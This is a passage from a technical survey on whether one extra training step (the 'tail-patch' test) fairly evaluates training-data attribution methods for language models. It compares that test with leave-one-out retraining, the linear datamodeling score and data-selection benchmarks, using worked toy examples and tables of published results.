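- the settings of the attribution method, such as how far it compresses the gradients;
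- the score for random passages, and the effect of the same steps on unrelated prompts;
- confidence intervals, preferably for the difference between methods on the same queries.

Each published study leaves out something important. Chang and colleagues describe the step and the unit clearly enough for readers to reconstruct both, but their tables have no results for random passages and no error bars. *LoRIF* includes error bars and learning rates but doesn't make the metric's unit clear. A table listing each target's probability before and after each step would let readers recalculate the score for any k and in any unit.

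## When does a step at the end of training misstate what an example did?

A tail-patch score measures how one extra training step on a passage changes the finished model. To use it as evidence of what the passage did during training, we have to assume that this step's effect tracks the passage's effect when the model first learned from it. The two effects can differ in size, but if an extra step on the encyclopedia entry raises the probability of "USA" more than an extra step on an obituary does, the entry should also have done more to teach the model the answer. Related experiments suggest several ways this assumption can fail.

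### Saturation

Suppose the model learned from the encyclopedia entry early in training that Carleton College is in the USA. By the final checkpoint, the model predicts the entry's text well, so the entry's gradient is almost zero. The entry could then get one of the lowest scores, even though it contributed most to the model learning the fact.

The loss on a single token shows how quickly the gradient shrinks. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct token has logit $s$ and probability $p$, then

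$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = -(1 - p)$$

When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the gradient that raises its logit has a magnitude of 0.99. At a probability of 0.98, the magnitude is only 0.02.

The query can also be saturated, meaning the model already gives the answer a probability close to 1. Raising the logit of "USA" by 0.1 increases its probability by 0.024 if it starts at 0.400, but by only 0.002 if it starts at 0.980.

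Chang and colleagues' results fit this account. TrackStar's tail-patch score was about half as large on facts the model got right (+0.69%) as on facts it got wrong (+1.42%), although its mean reciprocal rank was almost the same for both groups (0.358 and 0.379). For the sentences labeled in T-REx as stating the fact, the score was lower by a factor of 3.4 on facts the model got right than on facts it got wrong.

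This suggests that some of the gap between stating a fact and moving the prediction comes from testing so late in training. The model may have little left to learn from a sentence that states a fact it already knows, even if it learned the fact from similar sentences. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because TrackStar's sentences also had the larger effect on facts the model got wrong. BM25 doesn't entirely fit the pattern either. Its results often state the fact, but their score fell only by a factor of 2.2.

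Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Tyler Chang, who led the work on TrackStar, is a different researcher.) The team resumed pretraining OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the training batches. At every step, they measured the log-likelihood of short phrases in 1,800 test sentences about these passages.

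The log-likelihood jumped soon after the model trained on a passage, and the jump was larger the first time than when the model trained on the passage again. A tail-patch step on a C4 passage is always a repeat, because the model has already trained on that passage.

The same experiment shows that a finished model can still learn a new fact from one passage, so saturation isn't a general loss of the ability to learn. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues inserted the passages at checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and the jumps were about equally large at all three. The test is therefore more accurate for passages the model hasn't absorbed than for those it has.

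Saturation also affects the gradient-based rankings the test is meant to check. The model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, but TrackStar's top passage for this answer was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Tyler Chang's team suggest that the model learned early that Munich is in Germany, so passages containing that fact produced only small gradients by the end of training. A tail-patch test wouldn't expose this mistake, because a step on one of those passages would probably change little too.

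Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints might reveal whether a step at the end of training misstates what an example did. Chang and colleagues had earlier checkpoints, since they tracked TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank through pretraining, but they took their tail-patch steps from the final one.

### Redundancy

Removing one of many similar passages, like the notice repeated on thousands of web pages, may change nothing even though adding another still helps. Ranking two passages by the effect of adding them can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by the effect of removing them, even in a model with only two weights.

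Weight $a$ is a general tendency to write "USA" after the word "country", and weight $b$ is a specific link between Carleton College and the USA. For the Carleton prompt, the model sets the log-odds of "USA" to $a + b$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b$$

The training data contain 1,000 web forms about other places, 600 of which give the country as "USA", and a single encyclopedia entry on Carleton College. Predictions on the forms depend only on $a$, so training settles where the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.60 on each form. This makes $a = \log(600/400) \approx 0.41$. Suppose the entry then pushes $b$ up to about 2.54, where the probability of "USA" for Carleton is 0.95. (The entry's effect on $a$ is negligible among so many forms.)

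We now take one more gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. For a form that says "USA", the gradient has size $1 - 0.60 = 0.40$, so the step raises $a$ by 0.04. For the entry, the gradient on each weight has size only $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$, so the step raises $a + b$ by 0.01.

| Passage | Effect of one more step on "USA" for Carleton | Effect of removing the passage and retraining |
|---|---|---|
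| One of the 600 forms that say "USA" | +0.19 points | less than −0.01 points |
| The only entry on Carleton College | +0.05 points | −35 points |

The form's tail-patch score is four times the entry's. But removing the form barely changes $a$, because the remaining forms keep it up. If we remove the entry, the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.60, because nothing else raises $b$.

The forms keep a large gradient, however many there are, because they contradict one another. No value of $a$ can predict both "USA" and "Canada" with confidence. Nothing contradicts the entry, so the model fits it closely and its gradient nearly disappears.

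Removing an example isn't always the better way to measure its influence. For a college without its own entry, the toy model relies entirely on the forms, yet removing any one form would make it seem that the form had no influence. The tail-patch step detects the kind of effect these forms have, but a form's high score doesn't show that the model's answer about Carleton depended on that form.

### Timing

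An influence measure can also take into account when the model trained on a passage. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) study the effect of removing a passage from one training step while leaving every other batch and the order of the batches unchanged. They call this trajectory-specific leave-one-out. As with the ideal version of TracIn, two identical passages can get different values if they were used at different steps.

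For plain gradient descent, removing passage $z$ from step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps raises the query's final loss by about

$$\eta_s \, \nabla L(q; \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla L(z; \theta_s)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $k$. The product in brackets describes how later steps change the passage's effect. If $s$ is the last step, the product drops out, leaving the learning rate times a dot product of gradients. This is also the first-order estimate of a tail-patch step's effect. So, to first order, a tail-patch step measures the influence a passage would have had if the model had trained on it last.

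Later training can greatly change a passage's influence on the model. Suppose the learning rate times the curvature is 0.01 along one direction. Each later step removes 1% of the passage's remaining effect in that direction, so after 1,000 steps only 0.004% remains. If the product is 0.0001 instead, 90% remains. Two passages with identical tail-patch scores could therefore have very different effects on the final model if it trained on them 1,000 steps before the end.

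The formula also helps explain redundancy. Under a common approximation, the curvature comes from the gradients of the training passages, so later passages with similar gradients reduce the effect of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text on quantum computing, which keeps more of its influence if the model sees few others on the subject afterwards.

They estimated these influences for Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a text collection. Batches from a very brief period at the start of training had a large influence on the final loss, batches from a long middle period had little, and batches towards the end had gradually more. The estimates are averaged over whole batches and concern the loss on general text, so they don't show when a model learns a particular fact.

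A separate experiment also suggests that the start of training matters. The researchers chose training batches by how well their gradients matched those of held-out text. Doing this only at the start, for at most 4% of training, gave about half the benefit of doing it throughout. Doing it only in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of the run, worked about as well as doing it throughout.

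Training data is usually shuffled at random, and it would seem odd to pay one writer more than another because the shuffle put her article at a better moment. For this reason, someone might prefer a score that ignores position, as the tail-patch score does. But a fair way to ignore position would be to average a passage's influence over many positions, and a tail-patch step measures it only at the final one, where no later training can undo the effect.

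### Forgetting

In the OLMo experiments, the log-likelihood started to fall again soon after each jump. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain survived:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t_{\text{peak}} + t) - \ell(t_{\text{before}})}{\ell(t_{\text{peak}}) - \ell(t_{\text{before}})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the test phrase, $t_{\text{before}}$ is the step before the model first sees the passage, and $t_{\text{peak}}$ is the step where $\ell$ peaks after the model last sees the passage. The value is 1 at the peak and 0 when the gain is completely lost. They found that forgetting follows a power law in the number of training steps.

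Forgetting affects a ranking when gains fade at different rates, as they did in this experiment. In one version, the model saw the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart, and in another it saw ten paraphrases. Exact repetition produced larger gains, but they also faded faster. By step 2,000, more than 1,000 steps after the last insertion, the two versions had reached similar levels. A test that measured only the immediate gain would have favored exact repetition, even though its advantage was mostly temporary.

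The immediate gain also depends on the query's wording. It was largest for a sentence copied from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a sentence that combined several statements in the passage. When the inserted passages were paraphrased, the gap between copied and reworded sentences almost disappeared. So a high tail-patch score for a passage that shares the query's wording may partly reflect short-lived memorization of the words.

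Measuring a gain after only one step can also understate it. Hoyeon Chang's team trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Its momentum spreads the effect of a passage over several steps, so the team looked for the peak gain in the 50 steps after each insertion. A tail-patch step that keeps Adam's saved state would show only the start of this rise. Tyler Chang's team avoided this by using Adafactor without momentum.

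An experimenter could check whether a gain lasts by training on ordinary text for a few hundred steps after the tail-patch step, then comparing the result with a model trained on the same batches in the same order without the tail-patch step. This would separate passages with a lasting effect from those with a brief one, but the comparison stays informative only for a limited number of steps.

### One step and many

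Two training runs that begin with a tiny difference tend to drift apart. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, derive a bound on the distance between the weights of a normal run and those of a run that gives some examples an extra weight $\epsilon$ in the loss:

$$\|\theta_{\epsilon,T} - \theta_{0,T}\| \le C \epsilon S \left(1 + e^{2AS}\right)$$

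$S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, and $A$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the loss. The bound grows roughly in proportion to $S$ when $S$ is small, but exponentially when $S$ is large. An estimate based on a small, proportional change in the weights is then no longer reliable.

A bound like this could be far too pessimistic, so they measured the drift in BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and in ResNet, an image classifier. In both models, the distance between the two runs did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly, even though the runs used the same batches in the same order.

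They then tested how long influence scores stay accurate. Starting from a checkpoint, they continued training with one example's weight slightly reduced and, at each step, recorded the change in loss on 16 test examples. They repeated this for 32 training examples and correlated the changes with influence scores computed at the checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, the correlation for TracIn scores never exceeded about 0.3, and it declined more slowly.

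These are small classifiers, and the loss of accuracy was in influence scores, not in a measured tail-patch effect. But a tail-patch step measures almost the same thing as a gradient dot product at the checkpoint, so its result is unlikely to remain a good guide for long after the dot product stops being one.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that evaluating influence methods by retraining from scratch is a mistake, because the methods can't predict that far ahead. They recommend testing them over a limited number of fine-tuning steps and reporting how the result changes with each step. By this standard, the tail-patch test is a reasonable check on gradient-based methods, though it measures the result after only one step.

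A fair objection is that this changes the question to suit the methods. A developer who wants to know which passages shaped a model over a whole pretraining run isn't helped much by a method that can predict the effect of one more training step.

### What if the final model is all you have?

Someone who downloads a model often can't rerun its training and has no earlier checkpoints. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* argues that this person can't find out how much a passage contributed to the model, but can instead ask how sensitive the model is to the passage now. It argues that the right way to measure this sensitivity is to train the model further.

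The researchers do this, as described earlier, both with and without an example. Their measure compares the query's loss after further training on $D_{-i}$, the dataset without example $i$, with its loss after further training on the full dataset $D$:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[L\big(q;\, \theta + \Delta\theta(D_{-i}, \xi)\big) - L\big(q;\, \theta + \Delta\theta(D, \xi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights from the further training, and $\xi$ is the random order of the examples. A positive value means the query's loss is higher without the example, so the example helps.

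The subtraction is necessary because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Further training would change the model's predictions even if no example were left out, and that change isn't due to example $i$. Averaging over random orders keeps the result from depending on one shuffle. The researchers averaged over 100 orders, although they got most of the benefit from 10 or 20.

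A tail-patch step is a rougher measurement, because it trains on a passage by itself and doesn't compare the result with ordinary further training. Subtracting the score for random passages would make a similar adjustment. To average over runs as well, an experimenter could take a step on each of several batches of ordinary text, once with the proponent included and once with a random passage in its place, and average the differences. This would also give the proponent a weight closer to the one it had in pretraining.

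The researchers compared their measure with the scores of gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, an image dataset and the film reviews. The gradient dot product and gradient cosine often matched the measure well at first, but less well as training continued. Most influence function methods stayed steady for longer but never matched it as closely as the simpler methods did at their best. All the methods matched it much less closely on the images and film reviews than on the tabular data.

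The simple dot product should do best when the tail-patch test takes only one step, so a version with 50 or 500 steps might rank attribution methods differently. The researchers leave open how much further training is right. Too little may have no measurable effect, but after too much, we are no longer measuring the model we started with.

Sensitivity is useful for some purposes. When the researchers gave a fifth of the sampled training examples the wrong label, their measure separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.995 on the film reviews (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and 0.758 and 0.627 on two tabular datasets. Schioppa and colleagues used influence scores to correct BERT's mistakes. They relabeled the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong answer, then trained on them for at most 50 steps. This worked much better than relabeling random examples with the same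 wrong label. For ResNet, the improvement was only about 2%.

But high sensitivity to an example doesn't make it the source of a particular prediction. On the film reviews, the same two of the 50 sampled training examples were the most influential for almost every test review. They seem to have affected how the model judged sentiment in general.

The researchers acknowledge that the defense also doesn't solve the problem of saturation, since a model may show little sensitivity to the passage that taught it a fact. On two small tabular datasets, they found that gradient-based scores were almost uncorrelated with the results of leave-one-out retraining, which fits their view that sensitivity and contribution are different quantities.

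On this view, the tail-patch test measures how much more likely the target would become if we trained this model on this passage now. That is useful to a developer choosing text for the next round of fine-tuning, but it is the wrong measure for deciding whom to pay for the model's knowledge. In the toy example, if payment followed tail-patch scores, whoever wrote a web form would be paid four times as much as whoever wrote the only entry on Carleton College, even though the model would lose 35 points if that entry were removed.

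## How well does the test agree with retraining the model?

Li and colleagues reported in *LoRIF* that on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, attribution methods with high tail-patch scores also tend to be good at predicting the results of retraining the model on part of its data. This is the best evidence so far that one extra training step can substitute for retraining. But the agreement is between averages for whole methods, so it doesn't show that removing a passage with a high tail-patch score from the training data would have changed the model's answer.

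### Leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out retraining measures how the loss on a query changes when one passage is missing from training, averaged over several random seeds:

$$\Delta_{q,i} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{s=1}^{R}\Big[L\big(q;\theta_{-i}^{(s)}\big) - L\big(q;\theta^{(s)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta^{(s)}$ denotes the weights of the model trained on the full dataset with seed $s$, $\theta_{-i}^{(s)}$ denotes the weights of the model trained without passage $i$, and $R$ is the number of seeds. A positive value means the model predicts the query worse without the passage. An attribution method does well if its scores correlate with these measured effects.

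Leave-one-out retraining removes the passage from the whole of training, while a tail-patch step adds it in one extra step. Leave-one-out therefore accounts for what the model can learn from other passages. A model that never saw the encyclopedia entry on Carleton College might still learn where the college is from the alumni obituaries.

*dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, comes with 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two simple digit classifiers, so that other researchers don't have to do the retraining themselves.

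In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues ran the check on GPT2-small with a training set of only 1,024 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They picked 50 of these passages at random before computing any attribution scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all the models started from the same weights and saw the same batches, except that the batch that lost a passage had seven instead of eight.

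They then calculated the rank correlation between the measured effects of the 50 removals and each method's scores. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over 487 queries, the correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377).

This is moderate agreement between retraining and the two attribution methods. The experiment doesn't test the tail-patch score, because it involved no tail-patch steps. It is also a weak test of the top of each ranking, because the 50 removed passages are about 5% of the data and on average include only one of a query's top 20 passages.

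The researchers could extend this experiment to test the tail-patch score directly by taking a tail-patch step on each of the 50 passages, starting from each of the 50 models trained on everything. That would need 2,500 single steps, far less work than the retraining they have already done. Correlating the gains from these steps with the effects of removal would show whether removing the passages that help in the tail-patch test also hurts the model.

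### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced alongside TRAK, gets a clearer signal by removing a large part of the data at once:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, such as half.
2. Train one or more models from scratch on each subset, and average their log-likelihoods for the query.
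3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the passages it contains. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured log-likelihoods across the subsets.
5. Average the correlations over all queries.

As a formula, this is

$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{z \in S_m} \tau(z,q)\Big\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \big\{f_q(S_m)\big\}_{m=1}^{M}\Big)$$

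where $\tau(z,q)$ is the attribution score of passage $z$ for query $q$, $f_q(S_m)$ is the average log-likelihood of the query for models trained on subset $S_m$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. If no two subsets tie, and $d_m$ is the difference between the predicted and measured rank of subset $m$, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

For an invented example, take a training set of four passages. For the Carleton College query, an attribution method gives the encyclopedia entry a score of 6, a list of colleges 3, a web form 2 and a page about a football match 0. There are six ways to choose half of the passages:

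| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured log-likelihood | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and list | 9 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Entry and form | 8 | 2 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Entry and football page | 6 | 3 | −0.7 | 3 |
| List and form | 5 | 4 | −1.1 | 4 |
| List and football page | 3 | 5 | −1.6 | 6 |
| Form and football page | 2 | 6 | −1.4 | 5 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS for this query is $1 - 24/210$, or about 0.89.

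Suppose the method had given the football page −10 instead of 0. The ranking would not change, with the entry and the list still in the top two, so a tail-patch score with k = 2 would stay the same. But the scores for the entry and the football page would now add up to −4, below the 5 for the list and the form, and the LDS would fall to 0.83. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out, one badly scaled score can lower the LDS, so a method needs sensible scores for every example. The tail-patch score depends only on which passages reach the top k.

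LDS is also limited because it adds up the scores of individual passages, and a sum of separate scores can't show that two passages are useful only together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model that predicts the outcome for a whole subset directly. On one task, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.164 with the outcomes, while the LDS of the separate scores was 0.031. A method can therefore capture the passages' effects and still get a low LDS because those effects don't add up.

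Leave-one-out is the extreme case of LDS in which each subset omits just one passage. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that LDS drops sharply in this case, as expected given the noise from retraining. Even with half-size subsets, the measurement is noisy when only one model is trained per subset. Researchers can average over more models, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* derives a correction for the remaining noise.

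### Removing the top-ranked group

Researchers can also delete a query's highest-ranked passages together, retrain the model and measure how much worse it predicts the query. Some instead count how many of these passages they must delete before the model's answer changes.

Retraining without the top-ranked passages is the retraining check closest to a tail-patch test, because both use only the top of the ranking. But it removes the passages instead of adding a training step on them, and the model has a full training run to make up for their absence. It also measures the passages' combined effect, which matters when they are redundant.

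Li and colleagues did this for ten queries with GPT2-small and the full WikiText-103 training set. They also tried deleting the lowest-ranked passages, and they repeated each run with three seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for a better prediction. The next table shows how perplexity on the query changed compared with a model trained on everything:

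| Passages removed | Top-ranked by LoRIF | Top-ranked by LoGRA | Bottom-ranked by LoRIF | Bottom-ranked by LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Some of the increase in the first two columns comes from shorter training. The models made the same number of passes through the data, so those trained on less data took fewer steps. But removing the bottom-ranked passages shortened training just as much, yet the models trained without them got better at predicting the query. The gap of about 17 points between the top and bottom 25% must therefore come from which passages the researchers removed.

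Both methods clearly find passages that matter, but it is harder to say which is better. For the top-ranked passages, LoRIF's lead is distinguishable from zero only at 25%, where it is 0.40 points (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.86). For the bottom-ranked passages, LoRIF has a small but clear lead at the three larger sizes.

Like the leave-one-out experiment, this one tests the attribution methods and includes no tail-patch scores. The 2025 version of the tail-patch test on the same corpus also used a query's top 128 passages, so the researchers could have trained on exactly the passages they removed and checked whether the queries with the largest gains from training also had the largest losses from removal.

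A tail-patch score ignores the information at the bottom of the ranking. An experimenter could test this part of the ranking with little extra compute by also taking tail-patch steps on the lowest-ranked passages, which should make the target less likely.

### Does a higher LDS go with a higher tail-patch score?

Li and colleagues compared the two scores on GPT2-small and WikiText-103. They drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained five models from scratch on each, 500 in all. They then calculated the LDS and the tail-patch score for several attribution methods, some with more than one setting, and plotted each combination as a point.

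They report "a strong linear alignment" between the two scores, with RepSim furthest from the line. They don't give a correlation coefficient or say how many points the plot contains, so it is hard to judge how strong the alignment is. These are the LDS values for the main methods, with the best setting for each:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 |
| LoRIF | 0.343 |
| LoGRA | 0.312 |
| TrackStar | 0.262 |
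| Gradient dot product | 0.058 |
| RepSim | 0.010 |

Li and colleagues, from the same group, found some supporting evidence in 2025. Learning how much weight to give each part of the network raised both the LDS and the tail-patch scores of all four methods. We wouldn't expect the two scores to improve together each time if they measured unrelated things.

The agreement is useful because the effect of one step at the end of training could easily have been unrelated to the effect of retraining on half the data. A method that ranked passages at random should do badly on both measures. But several features of the comparison limit what we can conclude from it.

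Some of the points are versions of the same method. LoGRA's LDS falls from 0.312 to 0.214 and then to 0.137 with greater gradient compression. Compression adds noise to a ranking, which should lower its tail-patch score as well. Plotting several such versions could therefore show a strong alignment between the two scores even if a different kind of method did best on each.

The main methods are also closely related, since all of them except RepSim use gradients. RepSim fits the alignment worst, although its LDS is also close to zero, so it does poorly on both measures. The table doesn't include the text-search methods BM25 and Gecko, so the alignment doesn't directly support the best-known tail-patch result, Chang and colleagues' finding that passages retrieved by TrackStar move the model further than those from text search.

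EK-FAC has the highest LDS in the table, well above LoGRA's. But in 2025 tests with the same model, corpus and number of queries, Li and colleagues found that EK-FAC had a lower tail-patch score than LoGRA. The two experiments may differ in other details, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Still, they suggest that even among gradient-based methods, the one with the higher LDS may not always have the higher tail-patch score.

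The comparison also used the batched version of the test, with long Wikipedia passages as queries. Chang and colleagues' original test uses separate steps and short answers, so it may not agree with retraining even if the batched version does.

Finally, an alignment between averages can hide disagreement on every single query. In this invented example, method X beats method Y on both averages:

| | Tail-patch, query 1 | Tail-patch, query 2 | Tail-patch, mean | LDS, query 1 | LDS, query 2 | LDS, mean |
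|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Method Y | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On query 1, method X has the higher tail-patch score but the lower LDS. On query 2, it is the other way round. Someone choosing a method for either query would pick a different one depending on which score they used, although a plot of the averages would show perfect agreement.

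Li and colleagues could check for this with the results they already have. They could compute how much two methods differ in LDS and in tail-patch score on each query, and see whether these differences are correlated across the 487 queries. A check on single passages would need something like the leave-one-out experiment, because LDS gives one number per query and doesn't measure the effect of any one passage.

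### Retraining a model of Project Gutenberg books

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* also checks its tail-patch scores by retraining, but on a much smaller scale. The paper proposes DABGO, an attribution method that trains one copy of the model to make a text the model generated more likely, and another copy to make it less likely. DABGO then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

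The researchers ran the check on a small GPT-2-style model trained on about 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For each of four generated texts and each attribution method, they deleted the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, retrained the model with the same settings and measured its loss on the text. Deleting 100 passages removed only about 0.6% of the training set.

The loss was highest after they deleted DABGO's passages, for all three group sizes. DABGO also had the highest tail-patch score with 20 passages:

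| Method | Tail-patch score, k = 20 |
|---|---|
| DABGO | 470.7% |
| Gecko | 258.5% |
| BM25 | 104.4% |
| TrackStar | 60.6% |
| Random passages | 42.8% |

The same method wins both tests. The paper plots the losses without listing them, and its text doesn't rank the other three methods, so the text only establishes agreement on first place. With four methods, two unrelated tests would have the same winner a quarter of the time. The results for the three group sizes aren't independent, because the top 100 passages include the top 20. The tail-patch winner is less stable at smaller k, with Gecko ahead of DABGO at 1, 3 and 7 passages.

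Unlike the paper's unsigned tail-patch scores, retraining shows whether the passages supported the text or worked against it. The loss rose when the researchers removed DABGO's passages, so as a group those passages supported the text.

Overlap between blocks of text complicates the removal test. The researchers split the books into blocks of 256 tokens, starting a new block every 128 tokens, so nearly all of the text appears in two blocks. When they delete one block, its first half remains in the block before it and its second half in the block after it. Removal may therefore have little effect unless a method also ranks the neighbouring blocks highly. This gives methods that tend to return neighbours together an advantage that may have nothing to do with how well they find influential text. A tail-patch step on a block doesn't depend on its neighbours in this way.

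The result is closer to a spot check of the tail-patch score than the validation the researchers consider it to be, because it covers four texts and they don't mention averaging over random seeds. It also leaves out their model of Wikipedia text, where BM25 scored much higher than TrackStar. That was their most surprising tail-patch result, and retraining could have shown whether it holds.

### Training for a short stretch

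Researchers can also train the model briefly on the passages that a method selects, for more than a single step but less than a full retraining run. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in a benchmark for attribution methods. It starts from a 1-billion-parameter model that has trained for 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Each method selects text from FineWeb, a web corpus, and the model trains for 200 more steps on about 100,000 of the selected examples while the learning rate falls. The method's score is the model's average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

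| Test | Change to the training data | Which examples count | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-patch | Add the top-ranked passages | Top k | 1 step |
| *DATE-LM* data selection | Add a large selected set | The selected set | 200 steps |
| Removal of the top group | Remove the top-ranked passages | Top k | Full run |
| LDS | Keep a random part of the data | All | Full run |
| Leave-one-out | Remove one passage | The removed passage | Full run |

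Training for longer on selected examples, like the tail-patch test, adds data to a partly or fully trained model. But it lasts long enough for the examples to interact and for some early gains to fade. It also measures general ability instead of the probability of one answer, so it can't show which passage produced which prediction.

The differences between methods were small. From the 10,000-step checkpoint, average accuracy was 46.7% with random text, 47.5% with BM25 and 47.6% with gradient cosine. From the 30,000-step checkpoint, it was 49.8% with random text and 50.3% with both other methods. Jiao and colleagues also add randomness to vary each selection, and report results for the best amount. With too much or too little, a method could do worse than random text. The score therefore depends partly on how varied the selection is, as well as on how well the method ranks individual examples.

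*DATE-LM* doesn't compare these results with LDS or tail-patch scores, but a similar experiment in *STRIDE* allows a comparison with LDS. It follows *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tunes a language model on the 1,000 examples that an attribution method ranks highest for each of 66 tasks. The next table uses results from *STRIDE* for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and FLAN, a collection of language tasks. F1 measures how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

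| Method | LDS | F1 after training on the selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 43.0 |
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 0.025 | 49.5 |
| LoGRA | 0.133 | 49.9 |
| LESS (gradient-based) | 0.164 | 49.5 |
| STRIDE | 0.193 | 49.7 |
| AirRep (trained text embeddings) | 0.211 | 49.7 |

All five methods beat random selection by more than six F1 points, but their scores are nearly the same, even though AirRep's LDS is eight times TF-IDF's. Selecting examples of the right task may be enough to get this gain, and word overlap can do that. This experiment isn't a tail-patch test, and F1 is a much coarser measure than the probability of a particular answer. Still, the result suggests that ranking methods by the effect of adding data won't necessarily give the same order as LDS.

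### Can we trust the score at 7 or 70 billion parameters?

The tail-patch score aligns with LDS on GPT2-small, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that it is a faithful metric for frontier models, where they can't compute LDS. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the alignment could weaken or disappear in larger models. OLMo-3-7B is more than 50 times as large as GPT2-small, and Apertus-70B is more than 500 times as large.

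The tests differed in more than model size. GPT2-small trained from scratch on one collection of Wikipedia articles. The larger models had already trained on vast amounts of text, and the tests on them used fine-tuning data, generated responses and hand-tuned learning rates. A model that has trained for longer may also have more saturated facts and have seen more redundant passages. Under these conditions, adding and removing a passage give different results.

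There is little other evidence at this scale. LoRIF beats LoGRA on the tail-patch test for both large models, as it does on LDS and leave-one-out for GPT2-small. This is consistent with agreement between the tail-patch test and retraining, but it is only one pair of closely related methods. The gradient dot product is less consistent with it. It came fairly close to LoGRA on OLMo-3-7B's tail-patch test despite its very low LDS on GPT2-small. Either the dot product works much better on the larger model, or a method can have a decent tail-patch score and a poor LDS.

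Researchers can reasonably use the score on a large model to choose between versions of a gradient-based method, such as two levels of compression, because the GPT2-small comparison covers this case best. Using the score to choose between a gradient-based method and text search is much riskier, as is using it to claim that removing a particular passage would have changed the model's answer.

Checking whether tail-patch scores and LDS still agree at 7 billion parameters would not require an enormous budget. Sun and colleagues computed LDS for Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on 100 random subsets of each dataset. Researchers could run tail-patch tests on the same models and queries and compare the two scores, though only for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues call LDS infeasible for OLMo-3-7B, but that model's fine-tuning set is larger, with 2.2 million examples.

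AirRep, their own method, would be an especially good candidate for this comparison. It ranks passages with a text embedding model trained to predict the effects of fine-tuning on different subsets, so it doesn't need the gradients of the model under study. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, its average LDS over four datasets was 0.262, compared with 0.185 for the best version of LoGRA. If AirRep also had the higher tail-patch score, that would be good evidence that the tail-patch test is fair to methods that don't use gradients. If it scored far below LoGRA, the alignment on GPT2-small would seem to hold only within one family of methods.

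## What does the test cost?

Testing one attribution method on Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model takes less than a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain it. Producing a gradient-based ranking for the test to check takes about half as much computation as pretraining.

### How much computation do the steps need?

Testing one method takes k training steps per query. Chang and colleagues used 5,415 queries with ten proponents each, which makes 54,150 steps. The experimenter also measures the target's probability once per query before any steps and again after each step, then restores the weights.

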